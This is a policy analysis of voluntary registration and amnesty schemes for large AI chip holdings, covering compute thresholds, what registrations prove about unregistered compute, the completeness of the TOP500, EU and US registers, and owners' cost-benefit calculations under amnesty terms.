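# Estimating Unregistered Large-Scale AI Compute from Voluntary Registration

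## What is being counted and what a register can prove

Voluntary registration of AI compute is a policy under which owners of large stocks of AI chips voluntarily tell an authority what they hold and where they keep it. The authority records each holding and the party responsible for it on a register. Some versions add an amnesty, a limited period in which the authority forgives some or all past violations by those who register. Others offer payment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a compensation programme for owners who bring their chips in. No government appears to have offered an amnesty for AI chips so far, so there is no direct evidence of what one achieves. However, some of what an amnesty could reveal about unregistered chips can be worked out by logic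 alone.

Large AI systems need many chips because they require so much arithmetic. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10^26 arithmetic operations as the standard trigger for extra scrutiny. Training at that size would occupy one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, for more than 3,000 years at full speed. Developers therefore spread the work over a cluster, a set of chips that share a building or a network and can work on one task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reserves "large-scale" for thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and puts frontier development in early 2025 at close to hundreds of thousands of chips. Deployment, which means running the finished model for its users,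 takes far less arithmetic per answer but has to serve many people at once. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the total quantity of chips as a key factor in the field's ability to train and deploy models.

Governments have taken an interest in AI chips mainly because they have nothing better to count. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so regulators use the amount of computation as a proxy. Baker and colleagues add that chips are more practical to count than other inputs because they are specialised and bulky, whereas electricity has many other uses and algorithms and data take up almost no physical space. With current technology, inspectors also need to know where a chip is before they can check how it is running. In October 2023, the United States issued Executive Order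 14110, which required cloud providers to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the episode as proof that such reporting is administratively feasible, but notes that its accuracy and completeness "remain untested under adversarial conditions".

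### Units

"Compute" can mean either a number of operations, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers), or the capacity of chips to perform operations, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Rules about training usually limit FLOP, but a register of holdings records FLOP/s, so converting one to the other requires an assumption about how long the chips run and what fraction of their capacity they use.

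Because chips differ greatly in speed, most of the literature converts them into H100-equivalents. The draft treaty sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15. Counting chips without converting them can mislead badly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

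A holding of 50,000 H100-equivalents can perform 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s (50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14), a little under half the threshold in the American order. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts, so the holding would draw about 50 megawatts. World totals give a lower figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts global compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which dates the release to January 2026, adds a power draw of over 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 33 megawatts for the same holding. Newer chips do more work per watt, which probably explains most of the gap. A reading of 50 megawatts at a substation could therefore indicate 50,000 H100-equivalents or 75,000, and a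 fixed threshold in megawatts allows more compute below it every year.

The H100-equivalent is a flawed measure when the concern is deployment, because running a model depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw speed. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when plain compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The draft treaty partly addresses this by also counting a cluster as large if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes).

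### The threshold defines the population

A register invites only holdings above some size. Those holdings are the target population, whether or not their owners respond, and every later statement about how much is "missing" refers to them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds of several proposals, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table converts these thresholds using 10^15 FLOP/s and one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and adds the threshold from the American order.

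| Rule | Threshold as written | H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: register and accept monitoring | more than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 kW |
| *A Narrow Path*: licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 100 kW |
| *Keep the Future Human*: licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*: prohibited | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human*: prohibited | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 100 MW |
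| Executive Order 14110: cloud provider reports | 10^20 operations per second, plus fast networking | 100,000 | 100 MW |

The highest figure is more than six thousand times the lowest. The draft treaty would require a cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents to be registered, *A Narrow Path* would make it illegal, and the American order would not have covered it.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips because a set of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals spend on chips, and because prohibited training runs would be impractically slow on exempt hardware. They consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A low threshold therefore makes the target population more complete but harder to check.

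The definition of a cluster matters nearly as much as the chip threshold. Under the draft treaty, two eight-chip H100 servers in one building total exactly 16 chips and are exempt, but a third server brings all 24 into scope. Baker and colleagues instead count all the chips that one entity controls, even across many locations. A firm with 16 H100s at each of a hundred unconnected sites has 1,600 by their count but nothing to register under the draft treaty, although the draft forbids dispersing chips to avoid registration. The draft also counts broken and surplus chips until officials certify their destruction.

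Thresholds also change, and their supporters disagree about the direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects the 10^26 FLOP threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. Scher and colleagues note that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen about threefold a year, which would push the threshold down unless something halts the trend. If an authority lowers its threshold from 1,000 H100-equivalents to 100, a great deal of exempt compute immediately becomes unregistered, even though no chips have changed hands. Year-to-year comparisons of the register therefore mean little unless the threshold stays the same.

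### Exempt, unregistered, hidden, misused

Four different things can lie behind the complaint that an authority "doesn't know about" some AI compute.

Some unregistered compute is exempt because it falls below the threshold, so its absence from the register is not a failure of the scheme. Counting exempt chips as missing therefore overstates evasion. Exempt compute can still be harmful, however, and Baker and colleagues concede that frontier AI may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

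Other compute belongs on the register but is missing for mundane reasons. A university department might buy three servers in three different years and not notice that together they exceed the registration threshold. Scher and colleagues worry about clusters that domestic authorities have "accidentally overlooked", and the owners of such clusters may need only a reminder. Under a voluntary scheme, some owners will also read the invitation and openly decline it. Their chips are not concealed, but they are still unregistered, because that term covers everything in the target population that is not on the register.

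Hidden compute is unregistered compute that its holder deliberately conceals. Baker and colleagues divide it by location. A concealed cluster can stand alone in an unknown building or sit inside a data centre that the authority already knows about. The second case is a problem for a register because an entry for a building does not prove that all the compute inside has been declared.

An owner can register compute honestly but use it for undeclared work. Even a complete list of holdings would not reveal this. Adding a column for use may not help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a registry in which data-centre operators log their workloads in broad terms, and concludes that an operator could likely falsify the log, for instance by splitting one large workload to look like several. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational violator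 will go wherever the chance of detection is lowest. A successful amnesty could therefore reduce the number of hidden chips without reducing the amount of forbidden work, because that work could move to registered chips.

### What 50,000 registrations prove

Suppose a government announces an amnesty and owners come forward with 50,000 H100-equivalents that were not on any earlier register. Write B for the compute that was unregistered before the amnesty and A for what is still unregistered after it. Then

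B = 50,000 + A, with A at least zero.

B was therefore at least 50,000. This lower bound can show that an earlier register was incomplete. If that register listed 450,000 H100-equivalents, it covered at most 90 percent of what it should have.

The equation gives no information about A. The authority would receive the same forms if 50,000 H100-equivalents were missing and every owner responded as it would if 500,000 were missing and one in ten owners did. In both cases, the lower bound it can put on what remains is still zero. A large response could therefore mean that few chips are left or that the problem was bigger than anyone thought, and the number of registrations is not enough to tell which.

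The floor on B should include only chips that exist, are above the threshold, and were in their owners' hands before the amnesty began. The last condition is needed because payment might tempt people to buy or import chips in order to register them. The authority also has to count each chip only once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and a register that accepts entries from both owners and renters will count some clusters twice. If 8,000 of the 50,000 fail any of these checks, the floor drops to 42,000.

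To set a lower bound on A, the authority needs something besides the register, such as an assumed limit on the uptake rate, the share of the target population that registers. If the amnesty invited only owners of unregistered compute and at most 80 percent of that compute was registered, then B was at least 50,000 divided by 0.8, or 62,500, and at least 12,500 remain unregistered. This bound is only as reliable as the 80 percent assumption. The authority could instead use a production total, for example from the registry that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes, which chip makers rather than chip owners would fill in. It could also use a second list from an independent source. If satellite images and a site visit establish that a cluster of 6,000 H100-equivalents exists and the register has no entry for it, then at least 6,000 remain unregistered, and this bound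 requires no assumption about anyone's willingness to register.

### Floors, estimates and upper bounds

Unlike a floor, a best estimate can be too high as well as too low. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing the company's AI hardware revenue by the likely price of each chip. Through October 2025, this gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive had given figures of 4 million and 3 million, so the Hopper estimate was somewhat high and the Blackwell estimate about 15 percent low. That is respectable accuracy, but it does not justify claiming that "at least" so many chips exist. To turn an estimate into a floor, the analyst has to set each uncertain input to whichever end of its range gives the smaller total, and the result is often disappointingly low.

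Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate a rough upper bound on unregistered compute, on the order of a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. This bound is uncertain because it relies on their judgement that analysts could trace most of the remaining chips to an owner, and because a known owner can still hide a cluster.

These numbers support different decisions. A floor can refute a claim that the register is complete, or justify paying for a search, since both conclusions hold even if the true figure is ten times the floor. A best estimate suits budgets and staffing, where guessing too high is about as harmful as guessing too low. Neither is much use to a government deciding whether to restrain its own AI programme on the understanding that a rival is doing the same. That government needs to know that the rival's hidden compute is at most some tolerable amount, and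 registrations alone cannot put an upper bound on what remains unregistered, however many arrive.

This is largely why Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission as the basis of a treaty. They write that it "can likely not provide the assurance needed", because Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was holding chips back. They add that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If owners registered 99 percent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 150,000, placed in a single cluster, would exceed every threshold in the table above.

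## How complete existing registers of compute are

Registers of AI chips are still mostly proposals, but several organisations have asked owners of supercomputers, data centres and other large computing sites to report what they have. Some of the resulting registers have run long enough to compare with outside estimates of what they should contain.

### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Its organisers have published it since 1993 and update it every June and November. Entry is voluntary. An operator runs High Performance Linpack, a standard test that times the machine while it solves a very large set of linear equations, and sends in the score. The published entry names the machine's site, builder and processors.

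Many operators never submit results to the TOP500 list. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, notes that some run the test while commissioning a machine but don't submit the result. It counted 45 new machines on the November 2025 list. According to TOP500 (2026), the November 2026 list had only 27, the fewest ever. Epoch AI estimates that AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a shortage of new hardware is unlikely to explain the low count. Most companies that build AI clusters probably see little benefit in a ranking designed for scientific computing, although Microsoft has entered one machine with H100 chips, which ranked seventh in June 2026.

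China used to have the most machines on the TOP500 list. CDRinfo reported 227 Chinese machines and 118 American ones on what appears to be the November 2019 list. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives 30 for China and 162 for the United States. Faster entrants push older machines off the bottom of the list, so a country that stops submitting gradually disappears from it even if all its computers keep running. China's drop therefore doesn't mean that its operators scrapped 197 machines.

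Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, has said it is well known that China has faster machines than the list shows and has been running them for some time. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* attributes the missing entries to fear that a listing would draw US regulators' attention and lead to more sanctions. Accounts differ on when the submissions stopped. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes a three-year absence, while Jon Peddie Research dates the last Chinese test result to 2019. Old entries stay on the list for years, so outsiders can't easily tell when an owner has stopped responding.

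In June 2026, a new Chinese machine called LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place, with a score of 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 operations per second), according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The fastest Chinese machine on the previous November's list had scored less than 0.1 exaflops. Earlier lists may not have missed LineShine, because the Shenzhen centre that runs it seems to have unveiled it only that spring. The machines that Dongarra described still seem to be absent, since the November 2026 list had no other big system from China.

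LineShine's owner also had a reason to show it off, because it uses domestically designed chips. Experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might reflect Beijing's desire to demonstrate self-sufficiency more than its position in AI. A machine entered for publicity is poor evidence about the machines that owners keep off the list.

### China's 1,882 exaflops

In April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, gets the ratio in its headline by comparing this figure with the Chinese capacity on the TOP500. The two figures are not directly comparable, according to the article.

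Part of the problem is numerical precision. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. AI systems can use much less precise numbers, which most chips process far faster. The Star estimates that the ministry's total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops by the TOP500's standard, or 8 to 16 times smaller.

Even that range may be too narrow. The TOP500's organisers also publish results from a second test, which allows lower precision for part of the work. LineShine scores 3.6 times higher on this test than on the standard one, the American El Capitan 9.2 times higher, and a machine owned by Japan's SoftBank 24.4 times higher. No single conversion factor suits all hardware, and the ministry's total covers an unknown mixture of chips.

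The ratio of 6,000 implies that the TOP500 showed about 0.3 exaflops for China. The Star's conversion reduces the ratio to roughly 400 to 700, while the extreme factors from the second test give a range of 250 to 1,700. The gap is still enormous, but it does not measure concealment, because the ministry added up a whole country's capacity, including small local centres, whereas the TOP500 lists individual machines above a cut-off. Much of the difference could be compute that was never eligible for the list, or AI clusters whose owners had no interest in entering it.

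If the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops refers to operations on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of the world total of 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The Star cites estimates that the United States holds between 50 and 75 percent of global capacity, so a Chinese share of 13 percent would not be surprising.

China's official list of its top hundred supercomputers has had a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* reports that their combined speed rose from 1.398 exaflops in 2023 to 1.406 in 2024, an increase of 0.6 percent. LineShine alone is faster than that entire list. Apparently, either operators were also withholding machines from the domestic list or its compilers were leaving machines out.

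### Data centres in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) established an EU database for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for very roughly 500 H100-equivalents. Operators must report each site's owner, location, floor area, power capacity, energy and water use, data traffic and server capacity. Sites that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. According to the EUDCA, the European data-centre industry association, this deadline applied even in countries that had not yet written the underlying directive into national law.

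By June 2025, 770 data centres had reported. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants for the European Commission, estimates that the EU has 2,199 data centres, so 35 percent had reported. The reporting rate varied greatly between countries.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
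| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Administrative differences probably explain much of the tenfold gap between German and Swedish response rates, since operators' honesty is unlikely to differ that much between the two countries. In 2024, the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, noted that only Germany and the Netherlands were collecting reports through national systems. Together, those two countries had a response rate of 65 percent, against 23 percent in the rest of the EU. But France did fairly well without a national system, so national systems cannot be the whole explanation. Ireland had trouble setting up its data collection, and many operators elsewhere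 filed late or ran into technical problems with bulk uploads.

The 35 percent figure is uncertain. Only about 600 of the 770 sites confirmed that they were above the 500-kilowatt threshold. The estimate of 2,199 includes an unknown number of smaller sites and relies partly on an online directory that operators join voluntarily. The consultants concluded that they could not calculate an accurate reporting rate. It would be about 27 percent if all 2,199 sites were large enough to report, and 50 percent if only 1,200 were. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) gives 36 percent as the share of eligible data centres, but the Commission's data do not establish how many were eligible.

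Other sources give conflicting totals. For the Netherlands, Uptime Institute (2025) found counts of 289, 194 and 184 data centres from two commercial directories and the national trade association. The 85 Dutch sites in the EU's first round would be 29 percent of the highest count and 46 percent of the lowest. The estimated number of missing owners can therefore depend heavily on which count is used as the total.

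Some operators could not have filed a full report. Just over half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The operator of such a centre may not know what those servers can do, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it does know. The regulation nevertheless told these operators to collect the information from their customers, a requirement that Uptime Institute (2025) called "unworkable". A register of AI chips would have the same problem if it relied on building operators, so it would need to put the duty to report on whoever owns the chips.

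The EU form would also miss many chips at sites that complied fully. According to the EUDCA, the duty to report server capacity covers only equipment installed after 6 June 2024. An operator with thousands of H100s installed in 2023 could leave them all out without breaking the rule.

### Blanks and errors in the reports

A register may list a site but hold very little information about it. Uptime Institute found that 27 percent of the Dutch facilities that reported had left out their energy use, and that these facilities had 48 percent of the total reported floor space. They were therefore about 2.5 times as large, on average, as the facilities that included it. The Dutch data would look more complete if measured by number of sites than by floor space. The same bias could be much worse for AI chips, because a single unregistered owner might have more of them than hundreds of small registrants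 combined.

Some answers were also implausible. EU sites reported an average of 17 megawatts of installed IT power, but the median was only 1.3 megawatts. Based on energy use, their IT equipment drew an average of 1.8 megawatts, about a tenth of the average reported capacity. A few huge entries, perhaps in the wrong units, would produce this pattern. Multiplying the average capacity by the roughly 720 sites that gave a valid answer yields about 12 gigawatts. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* gives the same figure for the entire EU's capacity in 2025. A third of the data centres could have had nearly all the capacity, but it is more likely that the average is wrong.

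A register with missing entries still gives a valid lower bound on total compute, but an exaggerated entry can push the sum above the true amount. Before using the sum as a lower bound, an authority has to check the entries, starting with the largest, because one misplaced decimal point there could outweigh all the small sites on the register combined.

### Does secrecy encourage reporting?

The EU keeps reports on individual sites confidential and publishes only aggregates. Schmidt and Joyner trace this rule to nearly identical amendments that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed in early 2024. Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers, quotes Microsoft's explanation that competitors and campaigners could otherwise use access requests to obtain commercially sensitive data. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission believes internally that publication might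 lead operators to stop reporting, despite their legal duty to do so.

The promise of confidentiality did not produce a high response rate, though nobody knows how many operators would have reported without it. Operators may also have doubted that the promise would hold. According to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), concerns over confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting, in 2025. Confidentiality also makes the data harder to verify, because outsiders cannot compare individual entries with satellite images or planning records to identify missing sites.

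A voluntary scheme in the same industry appears to have done much better. The Commission's assessment reports that operators with 90 percent of Europe's data-centre capacity have signed the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry initiative with targets for energy and water use. That figure is a share of capacity, so it is not comparable with 35 percent of sites. Only about 80 companies had to sign to reach it, and signing a pledge is easier than filing detailed figures for every building. Still, a voluntary scheme can evidently cover most of an industry's capacity if a few large companies own most of it and find the terms easy to accept.

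A proposed EU sustainability label may provide a better test of voluntary registration. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft under which large data centres would receive public grades from A to G, with the first labels due by August 2027. Sites below 500 kilowatts could join voluntarily. Without any such reward, 101 of these small sites reported in the first round, but 57 were in Germany, where national law sets the reporting threshold at 300 kilowatts. Most of the 44 in other countries had probably volunteered. The uptake rate can't be calculated without a count of all small data centres.

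### American surveys

In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, ordered commercial cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Mining is legal and, like AI, fills warehouses with specialised chips that run around the clock. The agency had used an emergency procedure to avoid the usual period of public comment. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within days the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the answers that cooperating companies had already submitted.

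The Commerce Department's reporting scheme for AI came closer to a true register of compute. Executive Order 14110 required the department to collect reports from anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large cluster. The department began in January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it had already identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful AI models. It could learn more about those companies from the survey, but it could not discover others, even if every company surveyed replied.

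A rule the department proposed in September 2024 would have filled part of this gap by making owners identify themselves. According to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling, *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024), US companies and individuals would have had to report every quarter if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either. They would also have had to give details of physical security, cybersecurity and safety tests, which is far more than a list of chips requires.

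The proposed rule covered only clusters with internal networking above 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the executive order, so a cluster with 200-gigabit links would no longer have been covered. The government abandoned the scheme in 2025 after revoking the order. Quarterly reporting never began, so there is no response rate to learn from.

### Registers of models and developers

Some newer rules ask for information about models or companies instead of hardware. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. A holding of 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of full speed would reach that threshold in about six days. A notification therefore proves that someone had access to a fair amount of compute, but gives little indication of how much they own. A cluster used only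 to deploy existing models would never trigger one. New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to register, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet. Its register would also list developers rather than chips.

Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded clusters would volunteer measurements from their chips, including power draw, clock speed and temperature, and describe the work the chips were doing. The first would be Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips on which researchers are developing an open model. This could give researchers known examples for testing verification methods, but it would add almost nothing to the search for unregistered compute. Alps is already on the TOP500, in tenth place in June 2026, and the proposal acknowledges that volunteers would be exactly the operators nobody is worried about. Operators could also falsify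 the readings, because today's chips report them through software that the operator controls.

### Owners with nothing criminal to hide

As far as anyone knows, hardly any of the owners missing from these registers were concealing a crime. Some broke a reporting rule, but their reasons seem to have been mostly commercial, political or administrative. If an amnesty leads owners to register 50,000 H100-equivalents, many of them may simply have ignored an earlier form or never received one. The registrations do not prove that any chips were deliberately hidden, so the lower bound on previously hidden compute remains zero.

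Ordinary non-response also makes it harder to find the few owners who are hiding something. Suppose that 1,000 owners have enough chips to register, and 20 of them are hiding a cluster and don't respond. If the other 980 responded at the EU's first-year rate of 35 percent, 657 owners would be missing from the register, and only 3 percent of those would be hiding a cluster. At Germany's rate of 73 percent, 285 would be missing, and 7 percent of those would be hiding a cluster. If the authority persuaded 95 percent of the lawful owners to respond, only 69 would be missing, and 29 percent of those would be hiding a cluster.

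Inspectors could visit everyone on a list of 69 names, but the authority would first need a list of owners from a source other than the register. Reminders do not always work either. When the Commission's consultants contacted authorities and trade associations in countries with few or no reports, they received one reply, which contained only ranges they could not use.

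## How the terms decide who registers

Registering would make little difference to most owners missing from today's registers. The decision matters more under an amnesty, because an owner who comes forward may escape prosecution but may also have to pay old fines, admit inspectors or abandon a project. Each owner has to weigh those terms against the likely consequences of staying off the register.

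### The owner's calculation

Consider an owner who cares only about money and treats a 20 percent chance of losing $10 million as a cost of $2 million. This owner will register if

fee + value lost to use limits + past liability not forgiven

is less than

chance of detection × (penalty + value of chips seized) + cost of staying hidden + payment offered.

Use limits are restrictions that come with registration, such as a ban on large training runs. The first sum is the cost of registering, and the second is the average cost of hiding, including any payment the owner gives up by not registering.

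Suppose a company has 1,000 H100-equivalents worth $30 million in total, or $30,000 each, which is close to the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The company broke export rules to get the chips and owes $10 million for doing so. Registering costs $0.1 million, and the use limits would cut the cluster's value by 10 percent, or $3 million. Hiding the cluster costs $1 million and carries a 20 percent chance of discovery, in which case the company would pay a $20 million penalty and lose the chips.

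Without forgiveness, registering costs 0.1 + 3 + 10 = $13.1 million and hiding costs 0.2 × (20 + 30) + 1 = $11 million, so the company hides. With full forgiveness, registering costs only $3.1 million, so the company comes forward. Forgiving any amount above $2.1 million would also make registering cheaper than hiding.

The table shows what happens under other terms. The last column gives the chance of detection above which the company would register.

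| Terms | Cost of registering | Cost of hiding at 20% detection | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgiveness | $13.1m | $11m | 24.2% |
| Half the liability forgiven | $8.1m | $11m | 14.2% |
| Full forgiveness | $3.1m | $11m | 4.2% |
| No forgiveness, $3m payment | $13.1m | $14m | 18.2% |
| No forgiveness, no seizure of chips | $13.1m | $5m | 60.5% |
| Full forgiveness, no seizure of chips | $3.1m | $5m | 10.5% |

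The threat of confiscation strongly affects the decision to register, even though registrants never face it. If the authority could only fine the company, it would need a 10.5 percent chance of finding the cluster, rather than 4.2 percent, to make full forgiveness attractive.

A $3 million payment has the same effect on this company as $3 million of forgiveness. But the government has to fund a payment from its budget, whereas with forgiveness it only gives up money it would probably never have collected.

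When deciding whether to register, owners respond to the chance of detection they believe they face, which may differ from the actual chance. Announcing a large inspection programme might therefore attract registrations before any inspectors are hired, while excellent intelligence might attract none if it is kept secret.

### Lawful owners and forbidden projects

An amnesty gives nothing to an owner who has done nothing wrong. If registration is voluntary, a lawful owner who declines faces no penalty or seizure and has nothing to spend on concealment, so the payment is the only term on the second side of the inequality. On the terms above, the owner of a lawful cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would register only for more than $3.1 million. Without the use limits, the owner would still want its $100,000 fee back. Since lawful owners probably account for most of the gaps in existing registers,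 a government that relies on amnesty alone should expect those gaps to remain.

At the other extreme, some owners would have to stop their projects. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let owners keep running existing models in monitored facilities. A company that only serves existing models to customers would lose little, but one in the middle of training a more powerful model would lose the whole project.

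Suppose such a project makes the cluster worth $60 million to its owner, although the chips would sell for only $30 million. Even with full forgiveness, registering costs the owner $30.1 million, which is the fee plus the $30 million difference. Discovery would cost the owner the $60 million cluster and the $20 million penalty, so at a 20 percent chance of detection, hiding costs 0.2 × (20 + 60) + 1 = $17 million. The owner stays hidden unless it thinks the chance of detection is above 36 percent. To get it to register at 20 percent, the government would have to pay it $13.1 million on top of full forgiveness.

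An amnesty thus tends to attract owners who have a past violation to clear up and no forbidden project to protect. If inspectors check 50,000 newly registered H100-equivalents and find no illegal training, they learn very little about the chips that remain unregistered.

### How much to charge for a confession

Amnesties are one example of punishing people less if they report their own offences. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard economic analysis of this practice. In its simplest model, an authority examines a random fraction p of the population and imposes a penalty s on every offender it finds, so an offender who does not confess faces an expected penalty of p × s. If the authority offers a reduced penalty r to anyone who confesses, offenders accept whenever r is no greater than p × s.

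Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r equal to p × s. A person deciding whether to break the law then faces the same average penalty as before, so the discount does not encourage offending. The authority also saves effort by not examining those who confess. If 100 of 1,000 companies were offenders and all of them confessed, examining one in five of the rest would take 180 examinations instead of 200. That saving is modest, but the authority would know about all 100 offenders instead of about 20.

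The same reasoning gives a maximum charge for the company in the example. Removing the threat of a fine and seizure is worth $10 million to the company, and registering would also save it $1 million in concealment costs. Subtracting $3.1 million for the fee and use limits leaves $7.9 million. The government can collect up to $7.9 million of the $10 million liability and still get the company to register.

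The government could charge more than this maximum if owners dislike risk, because they will pay more than the average cost of a gamble to avoid it. Inspectors' mistakes lower the maximum. If inspectors visit the right building but overlook the cluster half the time, the chance of detection falls from 20 to 10 percent, hiding costs $6 million, and the most the government can collect falls to $2.9 million. Kaplow and Shavell also consider prison. The threat of it makes confession more attractive, and the state saves the cost of imprisoning anyone who accepts the offer.

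Their result that every offender confesses depends on all offenders facing the same chance of examination, but chip owners face different chances. A large data centre has a conspicuous power supply and hundreds of people who know about it, while a few servers in a warehouse may have neither. If the government forgives half the liability in the example, owners who put their chance of detection above 14.2 percent register and the rest stay hidden. The unregistered clusters are therefore likely to be harder to find than the registered ones, and an authority that uses the registered clusters to estimate its future success in finding others will be too optimistic.

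A company may also register only some of its chips, say 1,000 of 5,000, in the hope of looking cooperative. Kaplow and Shavell's extended model, which has several offences of increasing seriousness, suggests how an authority might respond. In the model, the cheapest way to get honest reports is to examine most often the people who report no offence, less often those who report a minor one, and never those who report the worst. Anyone caught lying pays the maximum penalty.

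The last group escapes examination because its members have nothing worse to conceal. That reasoning does not apply well to chips, because the number a company might own has no natural maximum. A company that registers 20,000 chips could still have another 20,000 elsewhere. But the model does support forgiving only the chips that an owner declares, so that registering some chips does not protect the rest.

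### Waiting for the next amnesty

Kaplow and Shavell's discount is permanent, whereas an amnesty is a temporary offer made after people have already decided to offend. Someone who judged tax evasion worthwhile last year needs a reason to confess this year. Malik and Schwab (1991), in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, suggest that when people file a tax return, they do not know how much evading will bother them. Some later wish they had been more honest, and an amnesty lets them act on that regret.

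Companies can change their minds for more practical reasons. A new head of compliance may discover what a subsidiary bought, or an investor may insist on clean records before putting in money. Chips also lose value as they age, so owners give up less by accepting limits on their use. An amnesty might therefore attract a disproportionate amount of old hardware.

The same flexibility causes problems if people expect the amnesty. In Malik and Schwab's model, people report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely, and the government has to weigh this loss against the extra income that the amnesty brings in.

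The company with 1,000 H100-equivalents would also be tempted to wait. Suppose the government now forgives half its liability, so that registering costs $8.1 million, but the company expects full forgiveness in a year. If the risk and cost of hiding are spread evenly over five years, hiding for one year means a 4 percent chance of losing $50 million, plus $0.2 million for concealment. The company would then have a 96 percent chance of being able to register for $3.1 million. The total expected cost of waiting is about $5.2 million, so the company waits, although it would have registered at once if it had believed the current offer was final. Roughly even odds of the better offer would be enough to make it wait.

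If the company expected the same terms again, waiting would cost it about $10 million, so it would register now. The danger for a government therefore comes mainly from improving its offer, which it will want to do if the first round goes badly.

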